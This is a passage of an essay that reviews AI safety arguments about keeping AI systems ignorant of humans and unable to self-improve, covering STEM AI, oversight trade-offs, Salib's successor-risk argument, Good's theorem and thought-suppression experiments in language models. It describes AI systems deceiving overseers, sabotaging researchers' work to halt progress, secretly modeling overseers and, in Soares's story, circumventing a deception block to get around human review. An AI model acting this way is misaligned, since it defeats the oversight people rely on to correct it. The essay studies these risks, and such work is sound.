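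Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, has made a more general argument that a useful system needs a model of humans. Each bit of information about what people want halves the range of behaviours that a system might adopt, so *n* bits narrow it to one part in 2ⁿ. Specifying useful behaviour in a complicated world takes a great many bits, and a system that has them and interprets them correctly already understands humans very well. This argument seems convincing for a personal assistant but less convincing for a system that designs turbine blades, because engineers can supply many of the bits themselves as limits on weight, temperature and cost, which contain very little psychology.

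### STEM AI

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, also a safety researcher, described a simple training plan of this kind called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from these fields and use transparency tools, which are meant to reveal what a network is computing, to make sure that it was not modeling anything outside them. The result would be narrower than Yudkowsky's genie but far broader than a protein model.

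Hubinger left open whether this kind of training could keep up with other kinds. He was more confident that solving purely technical problems such as protein folding could bring enormous economic gains and help cure major diseases, which would be enough for some purposes. Leading developers have since taken a different route, and models such as Mythos 5 learn much of their science through pretraining on human-written text.

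But a STEM AI couldn't help make later AI systems safe, since that work involves thinking about people and what they want. It could leave the world with powerful new technology that made dangerous AI easier to build, and with no better idea of how to control it. Hubinger suggested directing the system towards technologies that might help indirectly, such as emulating a whole human brain, though he thought it quite unclear whether this would work.

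Hubinger also thought it was not enough to keep the model's own reasoning inside the permitted fields. A model that reasoned only about engineering might still solve an engineering problem by creating another model that reasoned about people, much as humans built calculators. He thought developers could deal with this either by trying to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to achieve a goal, or by making sure that any such search was limited to the immediate step. He hoped that either would be easier to enforce in a model that had never represented humans, who are themselves goal-seekers.

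### Does oversight teach a system about people?

Garrabrant and Shah discussed a related problem in a conversation in February 2021. Many plans for safe AI rely on human feedback. In one, iterated distillation and amplification, a system learns from human experts who have AI helpers, the improved system becomes the new helper, and the cycle repeats. If this process teaches the system about its teachers, a developer may have to choose between supervising the system closely and keeping it ignorant of people.

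Shah first thought that how much a system models humans depends mainly on its task and hardly at all on who provides the feedback. On that view, human experts could train a superb physics system that knew little about them. Garrabrant objected that the experts in such plans also supervise how the system reaches its answers. Their judgements of its reasoning reflect how they think, whereas the correctness of a physics answer has little to do with who checks it. Shah accepted this and said he hadn't appreciated it before. He guessed, with numbers he admitted to making up, that feedback on the process might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add only about 1% to a sales or marketing system, which would have to understand people anyway.

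If that is roughly right, close oversight undermines the exclusion most in the fields where exclusion looks most feasible. Going without close oversight is also dangerous, because a system that gets no guidance on how to reason has to discover this for itself, through something like evolution, and may end up thinking in ways that people can't follow. Garrabrant thought the two risks differed in kind and didn't claim to know which was greater.

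But he had changed his mind since 2019 about the main reason for avoiding human models. He now thought the main reason was to give overseers a clearer boundary to enforce. With perhaps twenty years of work, he said, people might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models humans legitimately, as part of a plan for supervising it, from one that is trying to manipulate them. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight but agreed that it gets harder as the permitted behaviour comes closer to manipulation.

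An audience member asked whether a general theory of agents would be excluded. A system that knew nothing about humans could still plan an attack on whoever was running it by treating them as an agent. Both speakers were inclined to exclude this subject too, but Garrabrant worried that it might be impossible to do anything very powerful without it, in which case the whole approach would fail.

Shah thought that a STEM system somewhat smarter than humans would be fairly safe, because it couldn't successfully betray people whose reactions it couldn't predict. He was far more afraid of a vastly smarter one, because if it had goals it would probably seek more resources. That would give it a reason to study the outside world, where it could learn about humans very quickly. Garrabrant answered that he wanted to rely on such a system only long enough to achieve something that would make the next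 step safer. Both thought the plan would probably fail. Shah considered human oversight more than a hundred times as likely to work, while Garrabrant, who wasn't satisfied with any plan he knew of, wanted researchers to pursue both approaches.

### Christiano's objection

In a comment on Arbital's page about the behaviorist genie, Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated distillation and amplification, wrote that he thought the idea was too unlikely to matter to be worth much attention while more urgent work remained. He said it would be shocking if people accepted such a massive loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. They would need to be extremely well coordinated, and all reasonable approaches to controlling AI would have to have failed. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He argued that if a system is more or less under control until it starts to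 think about people, something is already deeply wrong with it and will probably cause harm in some other way.

Kumar and Garrabrant's arguments answer Christiano's doubt about safety well. Developers can adopt the restriction without believing that their system would turn on them as soon as it understood them. They may think the system is sound and still want to limit the damage if they are wrong, just as a chemical plant keeps flames away from its tanks without expecting a leak. The restriction could also help them find the deep flaw he has in mind, since a system that can't model its inspectors is less able to hide things from them.

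Christiano's point about usefulness is harder to answer. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. Christiano didn't see how a system could carry out instructions well without being able to predict the user similarly well. Following an order to do no harm, for instance, seems to require predicting what the user would call harm. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious system might make a burrito without any idea of what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It would try to avoid unnecessary side effects and report any large effects it expected, so that a human could check them. This would lead to some needless checks, but Yudkowsky thought it could be a lot easier than teaching a machine everything people value.

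Christiano then proposed a variant that consults its human only occasionally and otherwise acts on a prediction of what the human would have said. He claimed that the variant could fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if the original system would have failed too. Yudkowsky (2015) replied on 31 December that this seemed true "so long as nothing goes wrong". One thing that could go wrong is that a person who hasn't seen the last 99 questions, because the system only simulated them, may respond differently to the next one.

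Christiano made the strong practical point that a system that always asks would need a human for every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become unworkable. But he also said that a system needs only very weak models of human behaviour to avoid most of the really bad failures. He meant this as a defence of predicting people, but it also supports the case for a behaviorist genie, which may have weak models of people. Such a genie might suit a project with a few large technical goals, whose staff could spend weeks on each decision, but it would be a poor product for a company that sells an assistant to millions of people.

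## The case that an AI could limit itself

Yudkowsky's genie and Hubinger's STEM system both depend on people to impose and maintain a restriction. That would be easier if the system had its own reasons to stay limited. It might decline to become more capable, or decline to learn about a subject even when the knowledge was freely available. There are arguments for both kinds of restraint, although many AI safety researchers expect a system with goals to show neither, because ability and knowledge are useful for nearly everything. Recent experiments test how well language models can avoid thinking about a subject.

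### Why most goals favour self-improvement

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal will have reason to improve itself, even if nobody gave it that aim, because improvement helps it reach its goal. Suppose a machine would make 100 tonnes of paper clips over its working life. If it spends the first tenth of that life redesigning itself to work twice as fast, it will make 180 tonnes. The same reasoning applies to proving theorems or curing diseases.

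Developers could try to block self-improvement, for instance by locking the system out of its own code, but Omohundro expected an intelligent system to treat such a lock as another problem to solve. In Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*, Yudkowsky writes that he would prefer the first general systems not to improve themselves as fast as they can, since a large jump in ability between training and testing is one of the main reasons to expect trouble. But with a simple block, the system would still search for a way around it, and the developers would be relying on a single defence that the system had reason to defeat. He concludes that any plan to cap a system's capabilities also needs a way to remove its incentive to improve itself.

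A brake of this kind is not reflectively stable, because the paper-clip machine would delete any of its own code that reduced the number of paper clips.

A limit is more likely to last if it is one of the system's own goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent will not modify itself if it accounts for the effects of modification and judges the future by its current goals. The paper-clip machine would refuse an edit that made it care about staples, because it would predict a future full of staples, which is bad by its current goals. By the same reasoning, a machine that valued both paper clips and staying below some level of ability would keep both values. The paper also proves, however, that an agent that maximises its immediate reward at every step does have an incentive to modify itself.

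But nobody knows how to write such a goal without gaps. It would have to cover any assistants and successors the machine might build. The agents in the theorem also differ from real systems. They already choose the best policy open to them, so they have nothing to gain from thinking better, and they know in advance what each modification will do to them. Real systems have a lot to gain and would know much less about what a modification would do.

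### Why a system might fear its successor

That uncertainty could make a system hold back. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2023) argued that an improved AI threatens the original in the same way that a superhuman AI threatens humanity. He takes three premises from the usual case for worrying about AI. The first is that ability and goals can vary independently, so a cleverer system may have any goal. The second is that most goals give a capable system reason to protect itself and gather resources. The third is that alignment, getting a system to pursue what its maker intends, is hard. Salib thinks these premises hold just as well when the maker is an AI. He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

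Salib argues that an AI could easily create a rival by copying its own goal into its successor, even though this ability might seem to give it an advantage over human developers. If the first machine's reward counts only the paper clips it makes itself, a second machine with a copy of that reward has a reason to make its own paper clips and take the first one's steel.

The two machines could share a reward signal, but a system can learn to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a system for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Similarly, the first paper-clip machine may have come to value bending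 metal, while a better machine discovers casting and comes to value that. The second machine would make more paper clips but fail by the first machine's standards. The first machine can't copy its real goal into the second either, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody can yet interpret. If the first machine retrained itself instead of building a separate successor, it would run the same risk.

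How strongly this deters a system depends on how much it could gain. If the paper-clip machine gets nothing when its successor turns out to have other goals, and the probability of that is *p*, then doubling its speed yields 180 × (1 − *p*) tonnes on average. This is more than the original 100 whenever *p* is below 44%. If the redesign made it ten times as fast, the gamble would be worthwhile at any risk below 89%. A machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible should therefore accept large risks for large gains. Salib's argument works better for a system with modest goals that it can already mostly achieve, or for one that considers alignment almost hopeless.

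### The order in which three abilities appear

Even a system with good reason not to improve itself might not recognise that reason. Salib therefore considers three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version with its present goals. The outcome depends on the order in which these abilities appear.

| Order of appearance | What the system does | Danger to humans, on Salib's first estimate |
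|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses to work on alignment | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can improve and align | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve and align | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

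Salib expects easier abilities to appear first, and he ranks seeing the risk as the easiest and alignment as the hardest. To see the risk, a system needs to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs an advanced grasp of machine learning. Building a capable system with the right goals is harder still, because few of the ways to build a capable system give it those goals. Human experience fits this ranking, since most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

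He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time once AI systems reached roughly human ability, at least if the systems had any influence over it. They would be clever enough to see the danger but not to remove it. The pause would give humans a chance to solve alignment first.

Salib also thinks some of the dangerous orders would be less alarming if they turned out to be likely. If alignment were easier than improving AI, for example, humans would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI. This is only partly reassuring, because a system that can align its successors with itself has solved a problem about its own goals, which may have nothing to do with human ones. A simple goal may also be easier to pass on than a complicated one. If so, a cautious system with complex, humanlike values would put off improving itself for longer than one whose only goal was to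 make paper clips.

The ranking also doesn't establish that a system that sees a risk would act on it. Humans understand the argument but keep building more capable systems, partly because each company or country expects its rivals to continue. Salib hopes that AI systems would cooperate better, because they might show each other their code or recognise that a rival is an exact copy, and because there might be only a few of them at first. He adds that they could also stop humans from building better AI, by corrupting researchers' data or planting bugs in their programs. Developers could hardly welcome this kind of restraint, because it would require the systems to deceive and sabotage the people in charge of them.

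### Safe upgrades and determined developers

Some improvements seem to carry little of the risk that Salib describes. A system could make copies of itself, run on faster chips, or use better software tools. Salib considers the first two. Exact copies begin with the same goals, but if the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", "I" means a different system in each copy, so the copies compete. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members intended. He accepts that better hardware is fairly low-risk, but the system might need to build a semiconductor factory, which people could notice, and a mind running at very high speed might develop new priorities.

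These answers seem too weak to rule out substantial gains. A system could rent computers instead of building a factory, and it could delete its copies after each task. In a reply to the online essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, a reader goes further and predicts that the first AI as good at research as a top human will find it fairly easy to improve itself while keeping its character acceptably intact. Such a system could experiment on its own program and on the process that created it, starting with something as simple as choosing better material to learn from.

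This reply matters even more for breadth than for capability. Salib's argument concerns changes that might alter a system's goals, such as retraining. Looking up facts about virology or office politics usually doesn't change the system's weights, so it poses much less risk to those goals. A system could refuse every redesign for Salib's reasons and still keep learning about new subjects.

Developers may also improve AI systems themselves. The essay argues that AI systems should refuse to help, because a company's next model would replace the current one rather than improve it. But it concedes that companies can punish refusals or keep trying until they get a model that cooperates. One commenter reports a tabletop exercise in which people playing AIs, all with goals their makers had not intended, refused to create superintelligences they didn't expect to control. This suggests little more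 than that people find the argument persuasive when they play an AI.

Salib recognised that humans might push past the plateau directly. In 2024 he wrote that GPT-4 didn't seem very good at machine-learning research. Two years later Anthropic decided to restrict Fable 5's help with such research, though this was the company's decision, not the model's.

### A theorem about bounded capacity

Another reason a system might accept a limit is to keep learning reliably. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied learners that can change the set of prediction rules they choose from. In their theorem, "capacity" means the flexibility of that set, which is different from skill at a task.

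They measure capacity by the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of examples that the set of rules can label in every possible way. Suppose each rule labels points on a line plus or minus according to the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree one can give two points any combination of labels, but they can't label three points plus, minus, plus, because each changes sign at most once. Their VC dimension is therefore 2, and for polynomials up to degree *d* it is *d* + 1. Polynomials of degree nine can fit any labels on ten points, even labels chosen by coin toss, so a perfect fit to those ten is no evidence about the eleventh.

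Now let *G* contain every rule that a system could reach by following its own policy for changing itself. According to the theorem, *G* is learnable if and only if there is some finite number *K* for which

VC(*G*) ≤ *K*

"Learnable" here means that, with enough examples, the learner will very probably come as close as anyone likes to the best rule in the set, and that the number of examples needed does not depend on their source. With *m* examples, the remaining shortfall is roughly proportional to √(*K*/*m*), ignoring logarithmic factors and the required degree of confidence. Four times the capacity therefore needs about four times the data to reach the same shortfall. If capacity is unlimited, no amount of data guarantees success for every possible source.

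A system can cross this boundary through a series of changes that each look sensible. For example, it might keep raising the degree of its polynomials by one, without limit, whenever this improves the fit to its current data. Limiting each set of rules separately would not prevent this. A set with only one rule has a VC dimension of zero, but a system that can move freely among all such sets can reach every rule.

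Wang and colleagues propose that a system accept a change only if it meets two conditions. The new rule must beat the old one by a fixed margin on separate test data, and the new set of rules must stay inside an overall set whose capacity the designers capped in advance. Each accepted change then very probably reduces the true error by at least a minimum amount, which limits the number of changes. If the system starts with an error of 30%, the best rule within the cap has an error of 10%, and each change must remove at least two percentage points, the system can make at most ten changes.

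The gates also need protection from the system they restrain, because a system that accepts whatever increases its immediate score may have reason to weaken them. That protection then needs protection of its own, and so on. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, having outsiders enforce them, or requiring every change to the gates to preserve the cap, but they don't claim to have solved this regress. Only the last option comes close to self-limitation, and it again depends on reflective stability, because the system must keep applying the requirement to itself.

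The theorem also supports a narrower limit than it might appear to. It gives a worst-case condition for learning from independent examples drawn from an unchanging source, and modern networks often learn well where such guarantees are very weak. A system that exceeded the cap would lose the guarantee but might still learn well. A cap on capacity also does not limit breadth. A network with a fixed number of weights, each stored to a fixed number of digits, has a finite VC dimension, yet a single such network can learn chemistry, law and football.

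*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same boundary to safety training. People can give a system only a limited number of corrections, and if the system can reshape its capacity without constraint, those corrections may stop carrying over to new cases. Developers therefore have a good reason to want a cap. The system shares that reason only if its goals include remaining correctable, or if it values reliable learning more than the immediate gains from growth.

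### Why a rational system accepts free information

Declining to model a subject conflicts with an older result. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, judged by the agent's own standards and weighted by probability.

Suppose that the probability of rain is 0.3. Taking an umbrella yields a utility of 6 whatever the weather. Going without yields 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, which averages 0.7 × 10 = 7, so without a forecast the best choice is to leave the umbrella at home. With a perfect forecast, you take it on the 30% of days when rain is coming and leave it on the others:

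0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.8

The forecast is worth 1.8, and a rational person would pay up to that much for it.

An imperfect forecast can help too. If it is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather, following it yields about 7.9. If it is right only 60% of the time, there is still a 61% chance of a dry day when it predicts rain. Going without then yields about 6.1, slightly more than the umbrella, so the forecast never changes the decision and is worth exactly nothing. But it does no harm. Writing *a* for an action, *s* for what the agent might learn and *u* for utility, Good's result is

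E_s [ max_a E(u | a, s) ] ≥ max_a E(u | a)

The left side is the average result of choosing after learning *s*, and the right side is the result of choosing without learning it. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that learns *s* can always act as if it hadn't.

This explains why an epistemic exclusion would be hard for a system to sustain by choice. Whenever the forbidden subject might affect one of its decisions, the system's own goals give it a reason to look. For an engineering system, knowing which arguments persuade its budget committee would help it make decisions, just as a weather forecast would. That knowledge would remain just as useful if the system were told not to acquire it.

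### When ignorance pays

Good's proof depends on several assumptions, and when one of them fails, an agent can be better off without some information. One assumption is that information takes no time or computation to acquire. In practice it usually takes both, so a system with limited resources may sensibly ignore information that has little bearing on its work. Another is that the agent draws the right conclusions. A system that knew it handled some kind of evidence badly could be better off without it, just as an examiner who suspects herself of favouritism may prefer to mark papers without names on them.

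Bargaining violates a different assumption, that other people's behaviour doesn't depend on what the agent knows. Suppose a car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good car is worth 6 to its seller and 8 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth 0 to the seller and 2 to the buyer. If neither person can tell which kind it is, the car is worth 3 on average to the seller and 5 to the buyer. They can agree on a price of 4, and each gains 1 on average.

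Now suppose the seller learns whether the car is good or bad, and the buyer knows this. The seller won't sell a good car for less than 6, and a buyer who can't tell the difference won't pay more than 5. Only bad cars sell, for perhaps 1. Half of the time the seller gains 1, an average of 0.5, so being better informed leaves the seller worse off.

If the seller could find out secretly, however, the price would stay at 4. The seller would keep the good cars and sell the bad ones, gaining 4 half of the time, or 2 on average. The seller therefore benefits from ignorance only if the buyer can verify it. The same could be true of an AI system and its overseers. If the overseers could check that the system had no detailed model of them, they might trust it with more freedom, and the system would then gain from staying ignorant. But if they couldn't check reliably, the system would gain even more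 by secretly learning about them.

Threats are similar. They can't influence someone who never hears of them, which was part of the case for the behaviorist genie.

Good's proof also assumes that learning doesn't change the agent's goals. This assumption fails for people who avoid reading about a drug because they are afraid of being tempted. When a neural network reads a chapter in its prompt, its weights stay the same, but training on the chapter changes the same weights that hold its goals. A system that accepted Salib's argument might therefore refuse to train on a subject but still look it up.

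Finally, a system could value not knowing something for its own sake, much as people respect privacy or avoid hearing how a film ends. Such a limit might be reflectively stable, because the system would judge a future in which it had learned the thing to be worse. But it would still need to know enough about the subject to recognise and avoid it.

### Telling a model not to think about a word

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic studied a small version of this problem in language models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), he asked models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a comparison condition, he told them not to think about the word.

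To test whether the instruction worked, Lindsey measured how strongly the model represented aquariums while it wrote about something else. A network's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in a space with many dimensions. Lindsey had already found a direction associated with each word. At each token of the sentence, he compared the model's activity with the direction for aquariums using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. For a baseline, he took similar measurements for words that had nothing to do with the task.

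All of the Claude models Lindsey tested represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. But in most of them, the word's representation stayed above the baseline even when they were told not to think about it. The results were similar when he replaced the order with an incentive, such as a promised reward for thinking about the word. Merely mentioning the word in a positive or negative phrase, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", had much less effect or none, so the models were responding to more than the presence of a "don't".

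The older and less capable models usually showed a larger gap between the two conditions, so control did not simply improve with general ability. In the newer Opus 4.1, the representation of the word faded to the baseline by the network's last layer, where the model selects its next token, while in the Claude 3 models it was still present there. Opus 4.1 could apparently represent a word without becoming more likely to output it.

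*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports a replication in 14 models with publicly available weights. The models came from three families and had from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion weights. In every model, the word's measured level was above the baseline when the prompt said to think about it. When the prompt said not to, the level was near the baseline but often slightly above it. The gap between the two conditions showed no clear trend with model size, although each family supplied only a few models. Because even the smallest models showed the effect, the paper offers a fairly simple explanation, which is that the instruction may mark the word as more or less worth attending to, without the model monitoring its own thoughts in any deeper sense.

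These experiments mainly compared a forbidden word with a required one and with unrelated words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) added a case where nobody mentions the subject. It used a newer method that finds, for each word in Claude's vocabulary, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later. When researchers told Claude not to think about something, the corresponding pattern was weaker than when they told it to think about it, but much stronger than when they never mentioned it. The patterns for "damn" and "failure" often became active too, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that the model notices its lapse. So leaving a subject out of the prompt keeps it out of a model's processing better than forbidding it does.

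An instruction not to mention a subject has similar limits. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, 136 writing prompts covering 17 concepts. The model used a word for the relevant concept in 10% of its answers without an instruction to avoid it, and in none with one. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the network's internal activity, with scores from 0 to 1. At the layer where the difference was largest, activity averaged over the whole text scored 0.16 when the prompt left the concept out and 0.79 when the model was told not to mention it.

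Part of that difference is expected, because a prompt that forbids white bears contains the words "white bear". But the score was still 0.66 at the same layer when the prompt described the concept without naming it, and two other open models gave similar results with these descriptions. The answers also stayed slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept on average. When told not to mention self-harm, for instance, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. Ramnauth and Scassellati caution that they haven't shown that the hidden representations caused this shift.

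Even perfect obedience in these tests would not change a model's breadth of understanding. A model that kept aquariums out of its processing for one sentence would retain its knowledge of them and could use it in the next conversation. Researchers have also seen models underperform on purpose, but those models still had the abilities they withheld. To narrow its understanding, a model would have to refuse training data or have knowledge removed from its weights, and none of these experiments gave a model either option.

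## The case that general capability cannot be divided

Removing a subject from a model's weights only helps if the model can't work the subject out again. Some researchers believe a sufficiently general system always could, because the ability that makes it useful in one field would also let it recover what it lacks in another. If they are right, developers can create lasting gaps in a system's understanding only if the system is weak.

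### Training for each task and generalising to new ones

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two ways in which a system can become good at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimise the system separately for each task. Ngo compares this to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere but still needs somebody to design each appliance. In the generalisation-based approach, the system handles new tasks with little or no specific training by reusing what it learned from other tasks. One of his examples is GPT-2, an early language model that was trained only to predict the next word of a text but set records on many other language tasks without further training. Ngo thinks humans work this way too, since people can run an airline even though neither evolution nor childhood trained them to do it.

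The difference between mastering one task and generalising to others is one of degree. AlphaZero trained only against itself but could beat opponents with other styles of play, and one could call that either. The difference still matters a great deal for limits on breadth. Developers can leave out a skill by not training it if the system has only the skills they trained, but if it generalises well, they can no longer tell what it can do from a list of its training tasks.

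### Ruthenis's threshold

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, and that once it does, developers can't remove its ability to deceive people while keeping its ability to engineer nanotechnology. Ruthenis compares separating these abilities to building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Ruthenis attributes such conclusions to Yudkowsky, among others, but warns that Yudkowsky may not accept the essay's explanation of them.

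Ruthenis thinks minds have a threshold similar to Turing-completeness in computers. A system is Turing-complete if it could carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory can tell whether a text contains an even number of brackets, but no such machine can check, for texts of every length, that each opening bracket has a matching closing one. With unlimited memory to write on and read back, it can check this and compute everything else that any computer can.

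To cross it, a system needs to be able to represent any new kind of object, including abstract ones such as a market. It also needs a planner that can use the new representation without practice. Suppose you forgot how to play noughts and crosses, heard the rules again, and had an hour to prepare for a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects that you would win easily, without having to discover everything by playing imaginary games. You could see from the rules that the centre square lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and an edge on two, so the centre is a good place to start.

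If one planner does this for every subject, Hubinger's STEM AI faces a serious problem. Different branches of mathematics deal with such different objects that a system able to invent a new branch could probably handle almost any new abstraction. By Ruthenis's reasoning, it would then be able to invent deception too. An engineering system would be even closer to deception, because it would also need knowledge of the physical world. Deleting an unwanted skill works only while a system is a collection of learned skills, since a general system can build a replacement.

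In a footnote to the essay, Ruthenis concedes an exception by imagining a second general intelligence that watches the first and deletes its module for perfect Python programming whenever the first tries to create one. The combined system would be worse at programming, although both parts have general intelligence. So a lasting gap is possible in principle, but whatever maintains it may have to be as adaptable as the system it restrains, and developers would have to trust the restraining system too.

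### How a forbidden thought could return

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described how an AI might rebuild a line of thought it was trained to avoid. In his story, an AI is designing an artificial microbe and sends instructions for experiments to human laboratory staff. Its developers penalised deception during training, so it learned to shut down any thought that leads towards deceiving the staff, including thoughts about how they review its messages. The story continues as follows.

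1. The AI prepares an unusually long message and checks its plan with a trick that has recently worked well, which is to simplify the plan and look for flaws. It notices that longer messages have brought disproportionately long delays. These occur because the staff read the messages before acting on them, but the AI can't pursue that thought. It estimates a chance of more than 1% that the message will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.
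2. It investigates the delays as it would any other obstacle. They depend partly on how novel the instructions are, and they correlate with the style of the questions that the staff ask that day. Its next thoughts would be about the staff, so the block stops them.
3. A process that monitors the AI's work detects only that something has stalled. It tries another general trick and restates the problem as a graph, a network of points and weighted links with a goal to reach. The AI already uses graphs for strategy games and for routing network traffic.
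4. The graph includes points for members of staff and weights for how carefully they check messages. The block has never operated on graphs, so it doesn't act. A search finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so small requests first.
5. The AI translates the solution back into the original terms and finds that it had all the necessary knowledge from the start. It now treats the blocked thoughts as a malfunction and starts trying to fix them.

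By this point the AI has found a way around human review, although none of the tricks it used is deceptive in itself. Extending the block to graphs might make the AI worse at strategy games. Soares's general point is that deceiving the staff would in fact help the AI reach its immediate goals, and a system that is good at finding useful facts can discover that fact in many ways. *Thoughts on Solving Deep Deception* also points out that one can mislead someone without ever explicitly wondering how to deceive them.

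Early success might not last. Suppose a block has a 99.9% chance of stopping each such route, independently of the others. A system that tries ten routes has about a 1% chance of getting past the block, but one that tries a thousand has a 63% chance. For this kind of reason, Soares says that honesty in an immature system would be weak evidence that a more capable one would be honest.

Soares calls his own story unlikely and overly specific. Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, asked why the AI would get around its block with something as exotic as graph search rather than a more mundane method, and Soares thought this a fair question. Training might also make the AI want to be honest, in which case it would use its ingenuity to stay honest. Soares thinks developers could in principle avoid the problem either by making it true that deception doesn't serve any of the AI's goals or by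 ensuring that its ways of thinking never combine to exploit deception. He thinks the second would take a far deeper understanding of the AI's mind than people who propose simply penalising deception seem to expect.

This AI knew a lot about the staff, and the block suppressed some uses of that knowledge without removing it. If the developers had kept the knowledge out, the graph would have had no points for individual people. The delays would still have been a clue, like the electricity bill in Yudkowsky's basement example, but the AI would have had to infer the staff's existence and habits from much less. Soares's argument therefore seems strong against suppressing a subject but considerably weaker against never teaching it.

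### Is general problem-solving one mechanism?

The argument that general capability cannot be divided depends on three premises: general problem-solving is one mechanism, that mechanism can be applied to any subject, and hard tasks require it. Any of these could be false even if the other two are true.

Ruthenis's evidence for a single mechanism comes mostly from humans. If no such mechanism existed, Ruthenis would expect animal minds to be more varied. Octopuses, for example, might regularly succeed by methods that people fundamentally could not understand, and people would be equally unable to understand much of the universe. As far as anyone knows, neither is true.

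In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, the commenter cfoster0 explains this differently. Animals and the universe did baffle people at first, and humans came to understand them because language and culture allowed knowledge to accumulate. Other animals may run similar learning algorithms with less to learn from. cfoster0 also thinks the comparison with computers supports the opposite conclusion. Extremely simple machines can be Turing-complete, and ordinary computers passed that threshold decades ago, which made every program possible but didn't make useful programs easy to find. If minds are similar, most progress comes from accumulating good concepts and rules of thumb, which developers already influence through training.

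Ruthenis replies that having new concepts isn't enough, because a mind must also be able to plan with them. An animal that tries a new fruit simultaneously learns to recognise it and finds out whether it is good to eat, whereas a person can plan from a description alone. This difference is real, but it could be one of degree.

Another critic in the same discussion accepts that universality is a yes-or-no matter but expects the abilities behind it to grow fairly continuously. A further comment offers a mathematical picture of how gradual growth and a sharp break could both occur. Take the sum

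1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The value of 1/(1 − r) is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9, but it grows without limit as r approaches 1. A system could improve visibly for years before the break. This fits GPT-4 better than a strict binary does, since it would be strange to say GPT-4 had no general intelligence at all.

Gradual growth would give developers more chances to test a limit before relying on it, but it wouldn't make the mechanism divisible, because a single planner that improved slowly would still serve every subject. Better evidence against the premise would be a network in which researchers could disable planning in chemistry without harming its knowledge of chemical facts or its planning in other subjects. Correlations between models' scores in different fields are harder to interpret, because companies train for many abilities at once.

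### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that intelligence can be ranked on one scale. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's description of "savant systems" that far exceed humans at some tasks and fall well short at others. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. By this definition, intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments, and there are a great many of both.

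They argue that combining all these abilities into one score requires arbitrary choices. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in handling objects, and another scores 60 and 50. If the two abilities count equally, the first system wins 60 to 55. If handling objects counts for three-quarters, the second wins 52.5 to 45. Neither weighting is obviously right, and real comparisons involve far more than two abilities.

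Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI systems combine strengths and weaknesses in ways we don't expect. In their example, a change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, give an absurd label. Critics have taken such errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing, but experiments in 2019 found that classifiers respond consistently to image features that people can't see. A single strange failure is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks general ability, just as an excellent result on one kind of test doesn't show that it has that ability.

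This weakens the inference that a genius engineer would also be a genius schemer. Mythos 5's scores in programming and legal work already show how uneven one model can be. But unevenness doesn't refute the idea of a single mechanism, since Ruthenis also expects general minds to differ in memory, computing power and skill. Nor does it show that developers can choose where the weaknesses will be. A strange intelligence may also be harder to limit safely, because a system that seems very bad at ordinary conversation might still influence people in ways its testers didn't think to check.

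### Can it be pointed at any subject?

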